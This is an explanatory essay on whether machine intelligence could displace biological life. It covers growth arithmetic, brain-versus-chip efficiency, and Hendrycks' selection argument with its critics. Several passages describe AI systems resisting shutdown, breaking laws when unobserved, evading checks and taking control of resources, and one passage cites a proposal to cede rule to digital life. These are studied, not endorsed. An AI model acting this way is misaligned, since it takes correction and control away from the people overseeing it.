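# Whether machine intelligence would outcompete biological life, and how it might own property, reproduce and expand

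## What would it mean for machines to outcompete biological life?

The claim that machines could outcompete biological life means that intelligent systems running on computer hardware could come to hold most of the energy, land, materials and money that humans and other organisms now use, and that they could do so without violence, by growing faster. Writers have argued over versions of this idea since the 1860s, and in the 2020s it moved from speculative robotics into the public lectures of leading computer scientists. Researchers can test some relevant abilities, such as whether a program can copy itself to another computer, but much of the rest depends on models, or on conjecture about machines that nobody has built.

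### Terms

A digital mind is an intelligent system that runs as software. The definition includes systems that are not conscious because competition does not depend on consciousness; viruses, for example, spread without it. Software can be copied exactly, and the same AI can run on any digital computer with enough computing power, a property that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls independence from the compute substrate.

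Machine life here means a population of digital minds together with the hardware and industry that keep it running and growing, because a digital mind that nobody runs is only a file. Today that industry would include chip factories, power stations and mines. The word "life" is used loosely, and biologists have no agreed definition of it. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, sorts the existing definitions into five families and tests small language models against the Darwinian one, which requires reproduction, heritable variation and differences in reproductive success. One objection is that software depends on machines it did not make. Hintze replies that no organism makes everything it needs, since a virus relies entirely on its host's metabolism and a human needs a mate and a supply of essential amino acids. This is a fair defence of the word "life", but it gives less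 support to the idea that machines could displace biological life, because a parasite that destroys its only host also dies.

A replicator is anything that causes copies of itself to be made and passes its traits on to them. Fitness is the expected rate at which a type of replicator produces copies in a given environment. Hintze counts only viable offspring, so a copy that cannot reproduce adds nothing to fitness. Fitness depends as much on the environment as on the replicator. For example, a language model is easy to copy in a data centre with electricity and staff, but could not be copied at all on a bare planet.

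One population displaces another when it takes over some or all of the other's share of resources. The displaced population may keep a small share or go extinct. Under the ecological principle of competitive exclusion, two species cannot stably share one niche (the set of conditions and resources a species lives on). Hintze cites the principle but leaves open whether AI and humans share a niche at all. Their needs already overlap somewhat. *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (2026) describes data centres as competing with plants, such as corn in Virginia, for space, water and sunlight, and with animals and people for water and energy. But people build data centres on purpose and expect something in return, so for now humans are choosing one use of land over another.

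### Four outcomes

"Outcompete" can mean several things, with very different effects on people. In the mildest sense, machines would produce a larger share of economic output. They could produce most of what an economy makes while people own the machines and spend the income, much as a farmer owns the tractor that does most of the ploughing. This is not yet displacement as defined above, because people still own the resources.

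Machines would outcompete biological life in a stronger sense if they controlled most resources. Digital minds, rather than people, would then decide how most land, energy and capital are used. They might own these resources legally, control them physically or digitally without owning them, or make decisions that people had delegated to them. This could happen without a contest. In *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo propose that humanity hand its position as "technological ruler" to a society of digital life forms, because such a society would be better at avoiding self-destruction.

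Humans might also survive with a small share of the economy. How bad this would be depends on the economy's size. A 0.1% share of an economy ten thousand times larger than today's would be ten times the whole of today's economy. But a small share can also mean destitution. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that if the production of digital minds continues until their wages only just cover the cost of running them, wages could fall below what a human needs to live on.

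The last outcome is extinction, either of humans or of the whole biosphere. A planet that had become uninhabitable for humans could still be full of living things, because many microbes don't need the crops, breathable air and moderate climate that people do. Ending the biosphere would require machine life to occupy or ruin nearly every habitat on Earth. Wild nature could also shrink a great deal while humans prosper, as it has under farming.

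### Why growth rates matter more than starting size

Machine life holds very little today, which can make the whole idea look remote. The arithmetic of exponential growth shows why a small start is weak reassurance. Suppose machine life grows at a constant rate r1 and everything else at a constant rate r2:

N1(t) = N1(0) · exp(r1·t)

N2(t) = N2(0) · exp(r2·t)

Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of the two populations:

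N1(t) / N2(t) = [N1(0) / N2(0)] · exp((r1 − r2)·t)

The starting sizes enter once, as a fixed multiplier. The difference between the rates sits in the exponent, so its effect compounds for as long as the difference lasts. Setting the ratio to 1 gives the time to parity:

t = ln[N2(0) / N1(0)] / (r1 − r2)

Only the logarithm of the starting gap appears here, which is why a huge handicap costs comparatively little time.

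If machine life starts with 0.1% of resources and its holdings double every year, while the rest doubles every 20 years, the two would be equal after about 10.5 years. A doubling time T corresponds to a growth rate of ln 2 / T, so machine life grows at 0.693 per year and the rest at 0.035, a difference of 0.658. The starting ratio is 999 to 1, and dividing its natural logarithm, 6.91, by 0.658 gives 10.5 years. After five years machine life would still hold under 3% of the total, and an observer could easily mistake it for a niche industry. About 10.5 years after the two were equal, it would hold 99.9%.

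These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured such rates for machine life. Varying them shows which ones matter. The table gives the years to parity when the rest doubles every 20 years.

| Starting share of machine life | Doubles every year | Doubles every 2 years | Doubles every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 15 | 133 |
| 0.1% | 10.5 | 22 | 199 |
| 0.0001% | 21 | 44 | 399 |

Cutting the starting share a thousandfold, from 0.1% to 0.0001%, only doubles the wait, while lengthening the doubling time tenfold, from one year to ten, makes the wait 19 times longer. An argument about displacement therefore depends mostly on whether a lasting difference in growth rates is possible, and how large it could be.

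The example assumes constant growth rates and unlimited resources, and either assumption could easily fail. Young industries often double yearly for a while and then slow down, and total resources would have to grow about two-thousandfold in the first 21 years. Shulman and Bostrom forecast that the number of digital minds would grow exponentially only "until limited by other constraints". Ecologists' competition equations include such limits, and they can lead to coexistence as well as exclusion.

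The limits matter for people too, because once total wealth stops growing, one side can gain only if the other loses. Until then, people can lose share without becoming poorer. In the worked example, the rest of the world is 44% richer than at the start when its share has fallen from 99.9% to half.

The formula also leaves out deliberate responses. Governments could tax machine life, ration its chips or electricity, or shut parts of it down, and they would have reason to do so long before parity. The formula doesn't account for dependence between the two populations either. If machine life needs human workers to build and repair its hardware, then r1 depends partly on their work and would collapse if they disappeared.

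### From Butler to Hinton

Dependence on human labour was already central to one of the earliest statements of the idea, *Darwin Among the Machines*. The English writer Samuel Butler published it as a letter, under the name Cellarius, in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. He had obtained a copy of *On the Origin of Species* shortly after arriving in the colony, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines. Butler suggested that Darwin's theory might apply to machines, with usefulness to people taking the place that natural selection has among plants and animals, so that humans are "ourselves creating our own successors".

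The letter is partly a joke, but Butler reasons carefully about how machine rule would work. He expected machines to keep people roughly as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat them well, because machines would need humans to feed them, repair them and help produce new ones. They would need this help until they developed reproductive organs of their own, which he thought a very remote prospect. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and said that if people could not do this, their servitude had already begun.

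A century and a quarter later, Moravec (1988), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, removed the dependence in *Mind Children* with the idea of a "genetic takeover". Human culture already evolves faster than human genes. Moravec argued that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture would pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, leaving human DNA "out of a job".

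Moravec also shifts easily between the four outcomes. In *The Universal Robot*, a later paper, machines replace people in every essential task and move production into space, leaving Earth as a nature preserve that they subsidise. In a 1995 Wired interview, excerpted by Elon University, he said robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. Yet in his *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he accepts that robots could "rather quickly" displace humans "from existence", and suggests arranging a comfortable retirement first. The analogy with children hides the difference between these outcomes, because parents die whether or not they have children, while humanity has no fixed lifespan.

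In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of *Mind Children* for The New Yorker, Leithauser (1989) faulted Moravec for assuming that machinery can duplicate whatever a mind does. The criticism applies most strongly to Moravec's plan to transfer human minds into computers. It applies less to displacement, because a machine would need to do the work that brings in resources to outgrow the human economy, but would not need to reproduce a person's mind.

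Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has used the title *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* for a talk at MIT, the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) and the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* (June 2025). One technical reason he gives to expect a digital advantage is that identical copies of a network can pool what each has learned. In the abstract for the MIT talk, he also says that people could probably not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted control. MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026) records that his lecture there in May 2026 also dealt with how humans might coexist with such systems.

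Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. This figure is a personal judgement, not the result of a model. The article also includes a rebuttal from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who holds that researchers are not creating beings but building "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real ones. Marcus may well be right that such systems lack inner experience, but whether they could win resources depends on what they can do.

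### What the displacement claim needs

Together, these arguments describe five conditions that would all have to hold at once for machine life to displace humans through its own growth.

1. An advantage of substrate. Minds on digital hardware would have to do useful work better, faster or more cheaply than brains and bodies, after counting the cost of the hardware.
2. Selection or a goal that turns the advantage into growth. A superior mind that neither seeks more resources nor attracts them stays small. Growth could come from competition among firms that favours whichever systems spread, or from an AI that pursues expansion for its own reasons.
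3. Reproduction. Copying the software is the easy part. Machine life would also have to renew and enlarge the industry beneath it, and Yamakawa and Matsuo, who want digital life to take over, concede that current digital technology cannot sustain itself without human help.
4. A hold on resources. Whatever machine life produces would have to stay with it, through law or through control that nobody manages to reverse. Otherwise the gains go to its human owners.
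5. No effective check. Governments, owners, rival AI systems and physical limits would all have to fail to stop the growth or cap it.

All five conditions are less likely to hold together than any one of them is alone. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 33%. The 80% figure is only illustrative, and the conditions are not independent, because an AI with a large enough advantage in ability might find it easier to secure resources and evade checks. The milder outcomes also require fewer conditions. For example, machines could come to produce most of the world's output while people still build and own all of them and keep the power to switch them off.

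## What can digital minds do that brains cannot, and the reverse?

People can already copy everything one digital machine has learned to another exactly, which is a large advantage over brains. Brains have the advantage of building and repairing themselves and learning from little data. Whether brains or digital hardware use less energy for the same thinking is unsettled, mainly because nobody knows how much computation a brain's work requires.

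### Mortal and immortal computation

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron affects the next. Because the weights are separate from the hardware, the knowledge outlives any one machine, and Hinton calls this immortal computation. A brain's computation is mortal because the strength of each synapse, the junction between two neurons, suits the particular neurons around it, so one person's synaptic strengths would be useless in another person's head. According to *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), Hinton coined the term "mortal computation" in 2022 for computation that "dies with the hardware".

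He had future computers in mind as well as brains. Digital chips need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, because they all have to behave the same way. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) describes an alternative, analog chips that save energy by using their own physics to compute. But no two of these chips are exactly alike, and a network that learns on one adapts to its quirks. Relying on the chip's physics therefore both saves energy and makes the network mortal.

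Mortal computers can still teach each other. A younger one can learn to imitate the outputs of an older one, a process Hinton compares to education and calls slow and painful. People, for example, speak at about 200 words a minute, which carries only on the order of ten bits of information per second, according to *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

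Digital copies of a model can share what they learn without putting it into words. Thousands of copies start with the same weights, and each processes different data and calculates how every weight should change to reduce its own errors. The computers then average these changes and apply the average to every copy. The copies are then identical again, and each has learned from the data that all the others processed.

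A full set of changes to a model with 10 billion eight-bit weights, at the same precision, comes to 80 billion bits, or 10 gigabytes. Conveying that much through speech, at ten bits per second, would take about 250 years. Sending it would take under a tenth of a second at the network bandwidth that the chip designer NVIDIA lists for its 2026 Rubin processor.

The practical gap is smaller than this ratio, because a sentence can draw on what the listener already knows and much of a weight update is redundant. Averaging also works only between copies that share a design and starting point, so unrelated models have to learn from each other through examples, as people do. Pooling happens mostly during training. Olin-Ammentorp notes that brains need no separate training phase and can use new information at once, whereas what a model works out while solving a hard problem for one user does not reach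 its copies unless the developer later trains them on it.

### Copying, pausing and backup

The act of copying has few such limits. A digital circuit stores each bit as one of two voltage levels and restores a slightly wrong voltage to the nearest level. Errors therefore do not build up as data pass from one stage to the next, and a copy of a copy is as good as the original.

The full state of a running program is a set of numbers, so an operator can save it, switch the machine off, and resume a year later on different hardware, or start two copies from the same saved state. Nobody can do this with a human brain, whose cells start to die within minutes of losing oxygen. Simpler living things such as seeds, bacterial spores and frozen embryos can pause, but an embryo has not yet learned anything to preserve.

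Exact copies share every flaw, so an attack that works on one will probably work on all of them.

### Speed

A biological neuron can fire at most about a thousand times per second, and neurons in the human brain fire less than once per second on average. Processors switch billions of times per second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, while light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. These figures alone don't establish that a digital mind could think a million times faster than a person.

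That does not follow, because the brain's 86 billion neurons work in parallel, while a chip running a large network spends much of its time moving data. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a standard language model must read all of its weights from memory. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI processor from 2022, reads up to 3.3 terabytes per second, so a 10-gigabyte model takes about three milliseconds per token. At two tokens per word, that is about 165 words per second, or 50 times the speed of conversation. Spreading a model over many chips raises the speed, and a larger model lowers it. A fiftyfold speedup is still a large advantage in work that consists of reading and writing, but it helps little with work that must wait for a crop to grow or a medical trial to finish.

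Faster switching will probably not add much. Clock rates have stayed at a few gigahertz for two decades because doubling the rate typically more than doubles the power a chip draws, and all of that power turns into heat (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026, *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*).

### Which uses less energy?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single AI processor can draw 2,000. These figures alone don't show which is more efficient, because that also depends on how much work each does.

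For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts. His main method counts the signals that cross synapses and assigns a number of arithmetic operations to each. It suggests that 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

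NVIDIA publishes specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin processors, which can perform 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 100 million joules per second, that is 1.6 × 10^12 operations per joule, counting the power of the whole site. With less precise 4-bit numbers, the figure rises to 1.4 × 10^13.

The power a data centre would need to match one brain is the operations required per second divided by the operations per joule. Carlsmith's central estimate is 10^15 operations per second. At 16 bits, the hardware performs 1.6 × 10^12 operations per joule, so the data centre would need 625 watts.

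| Operations per second to match a brain | Power with 16-bit numbers | Power with 4-bit numbers | Compared with a 20-watt brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6 W | 0.7 W | Chips use 3 to 28 times less |
| 10^15 | 625 W | 71 W | Chips use 4 to 31 times more |
| 10^17 | 62,500 W | 7,100 W | Chips use about 360 to 3,100 times more |

Which side is ahead therefore depends on the estimate of how many operations per second a brain's work takes. With 16-bit numbers, the two sides break even at 3.2 × 10^13, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. The brain is ahead on his central figure, but a modest error in that figure could reverse the result.

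Other authors use different estimates and reach different verdicts. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts the brain at 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second. He also lowers the machine's efficiency to 10^12 operations per joule, because real workloads lose energy to cooling, idle time and data movement. He finds the brain roughly 30 to 3,000 times more efficient. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) puts the brain at 10^18 operations per second, which would make it about 25,000 times as efficient as the Rubin site at 16 bits. Olin-Ammentorp counts one operation for each signal that crosses a synapse, which gives the brain 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. The Rubin site exceeds the lower figure when it uses 8-bit numbers. Almost all of this disagreement is about the brain, since the chip figures differ far less.

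Olin-Ammentorp also compares energy per word, which avoids the problem. A brain that uses 20 watts while its owner speaks 200 words a minute spends about 6 joules per word. In public benchmarks of 12 language models running on recent NVIDIA processors, the models used clearly less energy per word. This is probably the best evidence that machines have caught up on some tasks, but the comparison treats all words as equally valuable, and the models' result depends on a condition that brains do not need.

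### Why operations are an imperfect measure

The condition is that the machine serves many users at once. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) models the energy cost of one step of neural network arithmetic on a graphics processor with 16-bit numbers. The arithmetic takes 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching the weight from memory takes 320. Processors become efficient by fetching each weight once and using it for a whole batch of requests. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token, for a batch of b requests, roughly as

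E(b) = (m·b + k) / b = m + k/b

Here k is the fixed overhead of moving the weights and m is the overhead each request adds. A hundred users can split k that a single user would bear alone, but answers arrive more slowly. A brain stores its memories where it computes, so it can attend efficiently to a single situation. A robot that has to carry its own processor and react to one stream of events loses much of the data centre's advantage.

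Memory is a separate constraint, and brains have far more of it per watt. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that human synapses hold between 59 and 590 terabytes. A Rubin processor has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, and the 100-megawatt site has about 12,000 terabytes, enough to match between 20 and 200 brains, which would use 400 to 4,000 watts. Machine memory has also grown more slowly than computing speed, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. The comparison somewhat understates what machines can store, because they can keep rarely used knowledge on cheaper, slower storage.

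Carlsmith's figures are also estimates of the operations a computer would need, not measurements of what neurons do. Multiplying two long numbers takes a chip one operation but takes a person a great many neural signals. Counting parts can also overstate a chip's capacity. When Carlsmith applies his own method to an older NVIDIA chip, allotting one operation to each transistor per clock tick, he gets 2 × 10^19 operations per second, which is 200,000 times the chip's real capacity of about 10^14. If the method overestimates the brain in a similar way, reproducing the brain's work would take much less computing than the method suggests.

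On the other hand, researchers have had a wiring map of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, they still had no simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. The counts may leave out some of what neurons do.

### Energy from sunlight

Comparing only brains with chips also leaves out where the energy comes from and the body a brain needs, both of which change the result. Crops typically store about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them over a year, while mass-market solar panels turn more than 20% into electricity. A resting human uses about 100 watts in all, which takes 10,000 watts of sunlight at 1% efficiency, even if people could eat the whole plant. A digital mind using 625 watts, based on Carlsmith's central estimate, needs about 3,100 watts of sunlight at 20%.

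On these assumptions, the digital mind needs less than a third as much sunlight as the person, although its chips use 31 times as much power as the brain. If matching a brain took 10^17 operations per second, the digital mind would need about 31 times as much sunlight as the person. The calculation leaves out the energy used to make chips, panels and batteries, and the power a robot body would need to do the work a person does by hand.

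Plants make up for their inefficiency in other ways. A leaf assembles itself from air, water and a few minerals, while a solar panel has to be made in a factory. Plants also store energy as sugar and starch, without needing a battery.

### Vacuum, radiation and temperature

Electronics need no air, water or food, and they can work in places that would quickly kill a person. In a vacuum, their main difficulty is getting rid of heat, because there is no air to carry it away and they can only radiate it. Some chips work from about −55 °C to 125 °C, whereas the inside of a human body has to stay close to 37 °C.

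Radiation harms both people and computers. A dose of about 4 gray (the standard unit of absorbed radiation) kills roughly half of people who go untreated. Ordinary chips often survive tens or hundreds of gray, and hardened ones a thousand or more, although single particles can corrupt data at much lower doses. Hardened chips are usually slower than the best commercial ones, so a machine built for space loses some of the performance in the table above. How much this matters for travel between stars depends on the length of the journey.

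These advantages over humans shrink when the comparison includes other organisms. Some microbes grow at about 120 °C, the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* survives radiation doses of around 5,000 gray, and dried tardigrades, animals up to about a millimetre long, have survived exposure to open space. None of these organisms can reason, but they would still be part of a contest for habitats.

### What biology does better

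A living cell builds its own working parts at ordinary temperatures, mostly from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Chip factories need extremely pure silicon, high-temperature processing and machines that only a few companies can make. People can raise children in a farming village that has none of the industry needed to make a processor. A healthy person can also live for weeks without food, whereas a data centre that loses power stops as soon as its backup supplies run out.

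Bodies also repair themselves while they work. Carlsmith cites a study of people who had one half of the brain surgically removed or disconnected because of severe epilepsy. In 34 of 53 patients, IQ changed by less than 15 points. A chip that lost half its circuits would normally stop working. An operator can instead restore a digital system by loading a backup onto a new machine, but somebody has to supply the machine.

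The brain's ability to repair itself is a strength, but the brain also depends on it. *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) argues that neural activity uses up the structure it runs on. This close link between computation and material also helps explain why the brain needs so little power. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) attributes the low power use to short wiring in three dimensions, a mixture of analog and spike-like signals, and a tolerance of noise that digital designers use energy to remove.

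People also learn from far less data than models do. Someone who heard conversation for 16 hours a day until the age of 25 would take in about 1.8 billion words. NVIDIA uses a model trained on 100 trillion tokens as a test case for its new hardware. That is roughly 50 trillion words, nearly 30,000 times as many as the person heard. The person has also had 25 years of sight and touch, and a brain already shaped by evolution, while the model covers many more subjects than anyone could study. But the gap is so large that these differences are unlikely to explain all of it.

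Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a person uses about as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a model with 10 billion weights. At 100 watts, the human body uses about 22 megawatt-hours in that time. The largest training runs take thousands of megawatt-hours, and a run of 10,000 would match the bodily energy of about 460 people growing up to the age of 25. But a model can be copied once it is trained, while every child has to learn from the start. If the copies together did the work of more than 460 people, training them would have taken less energy than those people's bodies used by the age of 25.

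### Advantages that depend on future engineering

AI systems can already be copied exactly and backed up, and they can pool their training and produce text quickly. They are not yet more energy-efficient than brains across everything that brains do, unless the lowest estimates of the brain's computation are right. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) suggests that they could be soon, because a 40% annual improvement would close a 31-fold gap in about ten years.

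Recent chips suggest that trend may be slowing. The H100 of 2022 performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule with 16-bit numbers. Sharma puts the power of a Rubin chip at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, which implies 1.7 to 2.2 × 10^12 operations per joule. That is at most 1.6 times better after four years, when 40% a year would have given 3.8 times. Much of the recent progress has come from using less precise numbers, and designers cannot go far below four bits.

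Physics leaves plenty of room for computing to become more energy-efficient. Under Landauer's principle, irreversible computing, which erases information, must release at least k·T·ln 2 of heat per bit erased, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. An erased bit ends in the same state whether it started as 0 or 1, so the computer's entropy falls, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, one joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

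An ordinary operation on a current chip erases many bits, and the Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase each one. Carlsmith estimates that a computer at this limit, with today's circuit designs and the brain's 20 watts, could perform about 10^19 operations per second. That is roughly 300,000 times as many operations per joule as the Rubin site performs at 16 bits. The limit also applies to any information that a brain erases, so it favours neither brains nor computers. Computers that erase almost nothing could in principle use less energy per operation, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

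The most obvious way to match the brain's energy efficiency is to let analog hardware compute with its own physics, as the brain does. Such machines would be mortal in Hinton's sense, meaning that what they learn is tied to their particular hardware. Their owners could still load a digital master copy onto each analog chip, but each chip would probably need to be adjusted individually, and whatever it learned afterwards would be hard to share. A digital mind that became as efficient as a brain in this way might lose some of its clearest advantage today, which is that it is easy to copy.

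## Would natural selection favour AI over humans?

Digital minds need something that drives them to spread, however well they copy themselves and think. In living things, that drive came from natural selection. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, finds this reassuring because, he argues, AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct (quoted in *the selfish machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection also applies to AI and will favour systems that spread at people's expense.

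### The three conditions

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if many developers try to build unselfish ones.

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, each generation must resemble the one before, and some variants must leave more copies than others. None of these conditions requires DNA, and Hendrycks applies them to languages, car designs and web browsers as well as organisms.

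He thinks AI development meets all three conditions. AI systems vary because companies, armies and individuals adapt them to different tasks. They inherit traits when a developer modifies an existing model, reuses its design or training data, or trains a new system to imitate an old one. They differ in reproductive success because people adopt and copy some systems more than others.

The Price equation expresses the same logic in mathematical form. Let z be a trait, f the number of copies a variant leaves, and f̄ the average number of copies across the population. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a version that amounts to this:

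change in average z = Cov(f / f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z)

The first term is the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, and it is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is the average change in the trait between parent and copy, with more weight given to variants that leave more copies. Here z′ is the trait's average value among a variant's copies. The change can come from any source, such as random mutation in biology or redesign in AI.

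Suppose half of all AI models resist shutdown, and each of these leaves 1.2 copies for every copy left by a model that doesn't. After one generation, the resistant share rises from 50% to 54.5%. But if developers find and retrain a tenth of the resistant copies in every generation, the share falls to 49.1% and eventually settles at 40%. To eliminate the trait, they would have to retrain more than a sixth of the resistant copies each generation. Lewontin's conditions hold whether the share rises or falls, so they don't determine which traits will spread.

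### Why competition might favour selfish traits

Hendrycks expects competition among companies and among militaries to be the main selection pressure on AI systems. Companies start by giving AI systems small tasks and checking the results. After months without a serious mistake, the checks look like a waste of money and the companies drop them. They then set vaguer goals, such as planning a whole marketing campaign, and give the systems access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose business to those that do.

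The same competition would weaken the rules that AI systems follow. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The second will usually obey the law too, but can break it when doing so is profitable. Enforcement can remove this advantage if it makes the expected penalties exceed the profits.

Self-preservation could spread in a similar way. If two systems are equally useful, the one more tightly integrated into a company's daily operations will be harder to switch off, so it is more likely to survive and serve as the basis for later versions. Hendrycks adds that many generations of AI could pass within minutes, so selection could change AI populations far faster than it changes animal populations.

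### Selfishness without intent

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an individual's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, regardless of intent. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both. The fluke has no malice, but its behaviour spreads its genes. By this definition, an AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless has behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of a human being. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) likewise treats selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans.

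This definition doesn't depend on what AI systems want, but it is so broad that a power loom that sold well and put weavers out of work would arguably count as selfish. Showing that AI will be selfish in this sense is therefore much easier than showing that it will deceive people or seize power, the behaviours that would make it dangerous.

Animals also cooperate, and Hendrycks considers whether the same reasons would lead AI systems to cooperate with people. One reason is reciprocity, in which an individual helps another and expects help in return. It works only while both sides have something to offer. People cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, and he thinks highly capable AI systems would eventually gain as little from helping people as people do from helping ravens. They would still have a reason to cooperate as long as they depended on human labour.

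Another reason is kinship. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when

r · B > C

where r is the relatedness of the two individuals, B is the benefit to the one who receives help, and C is the cost to the one who gives it. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so helping a sibling pays when the benefit is more than twice the cost. Hendrycks words the inequality backwards, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. Humans share almost none of the information that an AI system passes on, so r is close to zero, and hardly any benefit to a human would be large enough. Two exact copies of a model have a relatedness of one, so selection would favour any sacrifice by one copy that helped the other more than it cost. AI systems might therefore cooperate very well with each other and not with people.

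### Blind selection and domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry of Ghent and Simon Friederich of Groningen accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that selfish AI follows. They base their reply on the work of Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. In his account, populations are more or less Darwinian depending on factors such as how accurately individuals copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes from one variant to the next, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Computer viruses, for example, are a marginal case because most spread without mutating.

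Boudry and Friederich add further dimensions on which AI development differs from typical natural selection.

| Dimension | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Largely changes that engineers choose |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including new designs |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many sources, including rivals' products |
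| Selection | Blind | By people with aims and some foresight |

The last row matters most to their argument. They compare AI with domesticated animals, meaning animals whose reproduction people control. Many dog breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders wanted them that way, and owners often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions because they vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, yet selection in these breeds has produced the opposite of selfishness.

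Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI is subject to selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, then predicts traits that only blind selection tends to produce. Their objection is logically sound, because the three conditions cannot support a prediction about selfishness unless we also know something about who or what does the selecting.

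Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People have bred dogs for fighting, and an army could choose whichever AI systems were best at killing. Hendrycks also anticipates the comparison with breeding. He argues that developers under competitive pressure cannot freely choose the traits they want, since a developer who breeds harmless systems may lose to one who breeds effective ones.

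Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has also made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and regulators set strict standards. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

The comparison shows that competition can reward safety, but aviation is an unusually favourable case. Passengers share the risk with the airline, and nobody can overlook a crash. A company could profit from an AI system whose harms fall on strangers or take years to notice. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI also has a far wider range of uses than aircraft and that engineers understand much less of how it works. They point out that breeders succeeded without knowing any genetics, though some of their crops turned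 out to be poisonous.

### A model with two variants

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion without a formal model. He wanted a model that recognised that people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least at first. He also wanted it to include people's ability to tie an AI's rewards to its results by contract, as employers do with staff, and to stop investing in systems that shirk.

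A simple model can capture the first of these. Suppose there are two variants of AI, a helper that users prefer and a spreader that is better at copying itself without human help. In each generation, users decide on a share u of all new copies, and the rest arise unaided. Users choose each helper a times as often as each spreader. Among the unaided copies, each spreader leaves b times as many as each helper. If helpers make up a share x of the population, their share in the next generation is

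x′ = u · ax / (ax + 1 − x) + (1 − u) · x / (x + b(1 − x))

When helpers are rare, each generation multiplies their share by about ua + (1 − u)/b. They die out if this is less than 1, which happens when

u < (b − 1) / (ab − 1)

When spreaders are rare, each generation multiplies their share by about u/a + (1 − u)b. They die out when

u > a(b − 1) / (ab − 1)

Between these two thresholds, both variants persist. If users prefer helpers two to one and spreaders are twice as good at unaided copying, the thresholds are one third and two thirds. At 70% user control, helpers take over completely. At 60%, they settle at 80% of the population, and at 30% they disappear.

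| Users' preference for helpers (a) | Spreaders' unaided advantage (b) | Helpers die out if users control less than | Spreaders die out if users control more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 5% | 53% |
| 2 | 10 | 47% | 95% |
| 10 | 10 | 9% | 91% |
| 2 | 100 | 50% | 99.5% |

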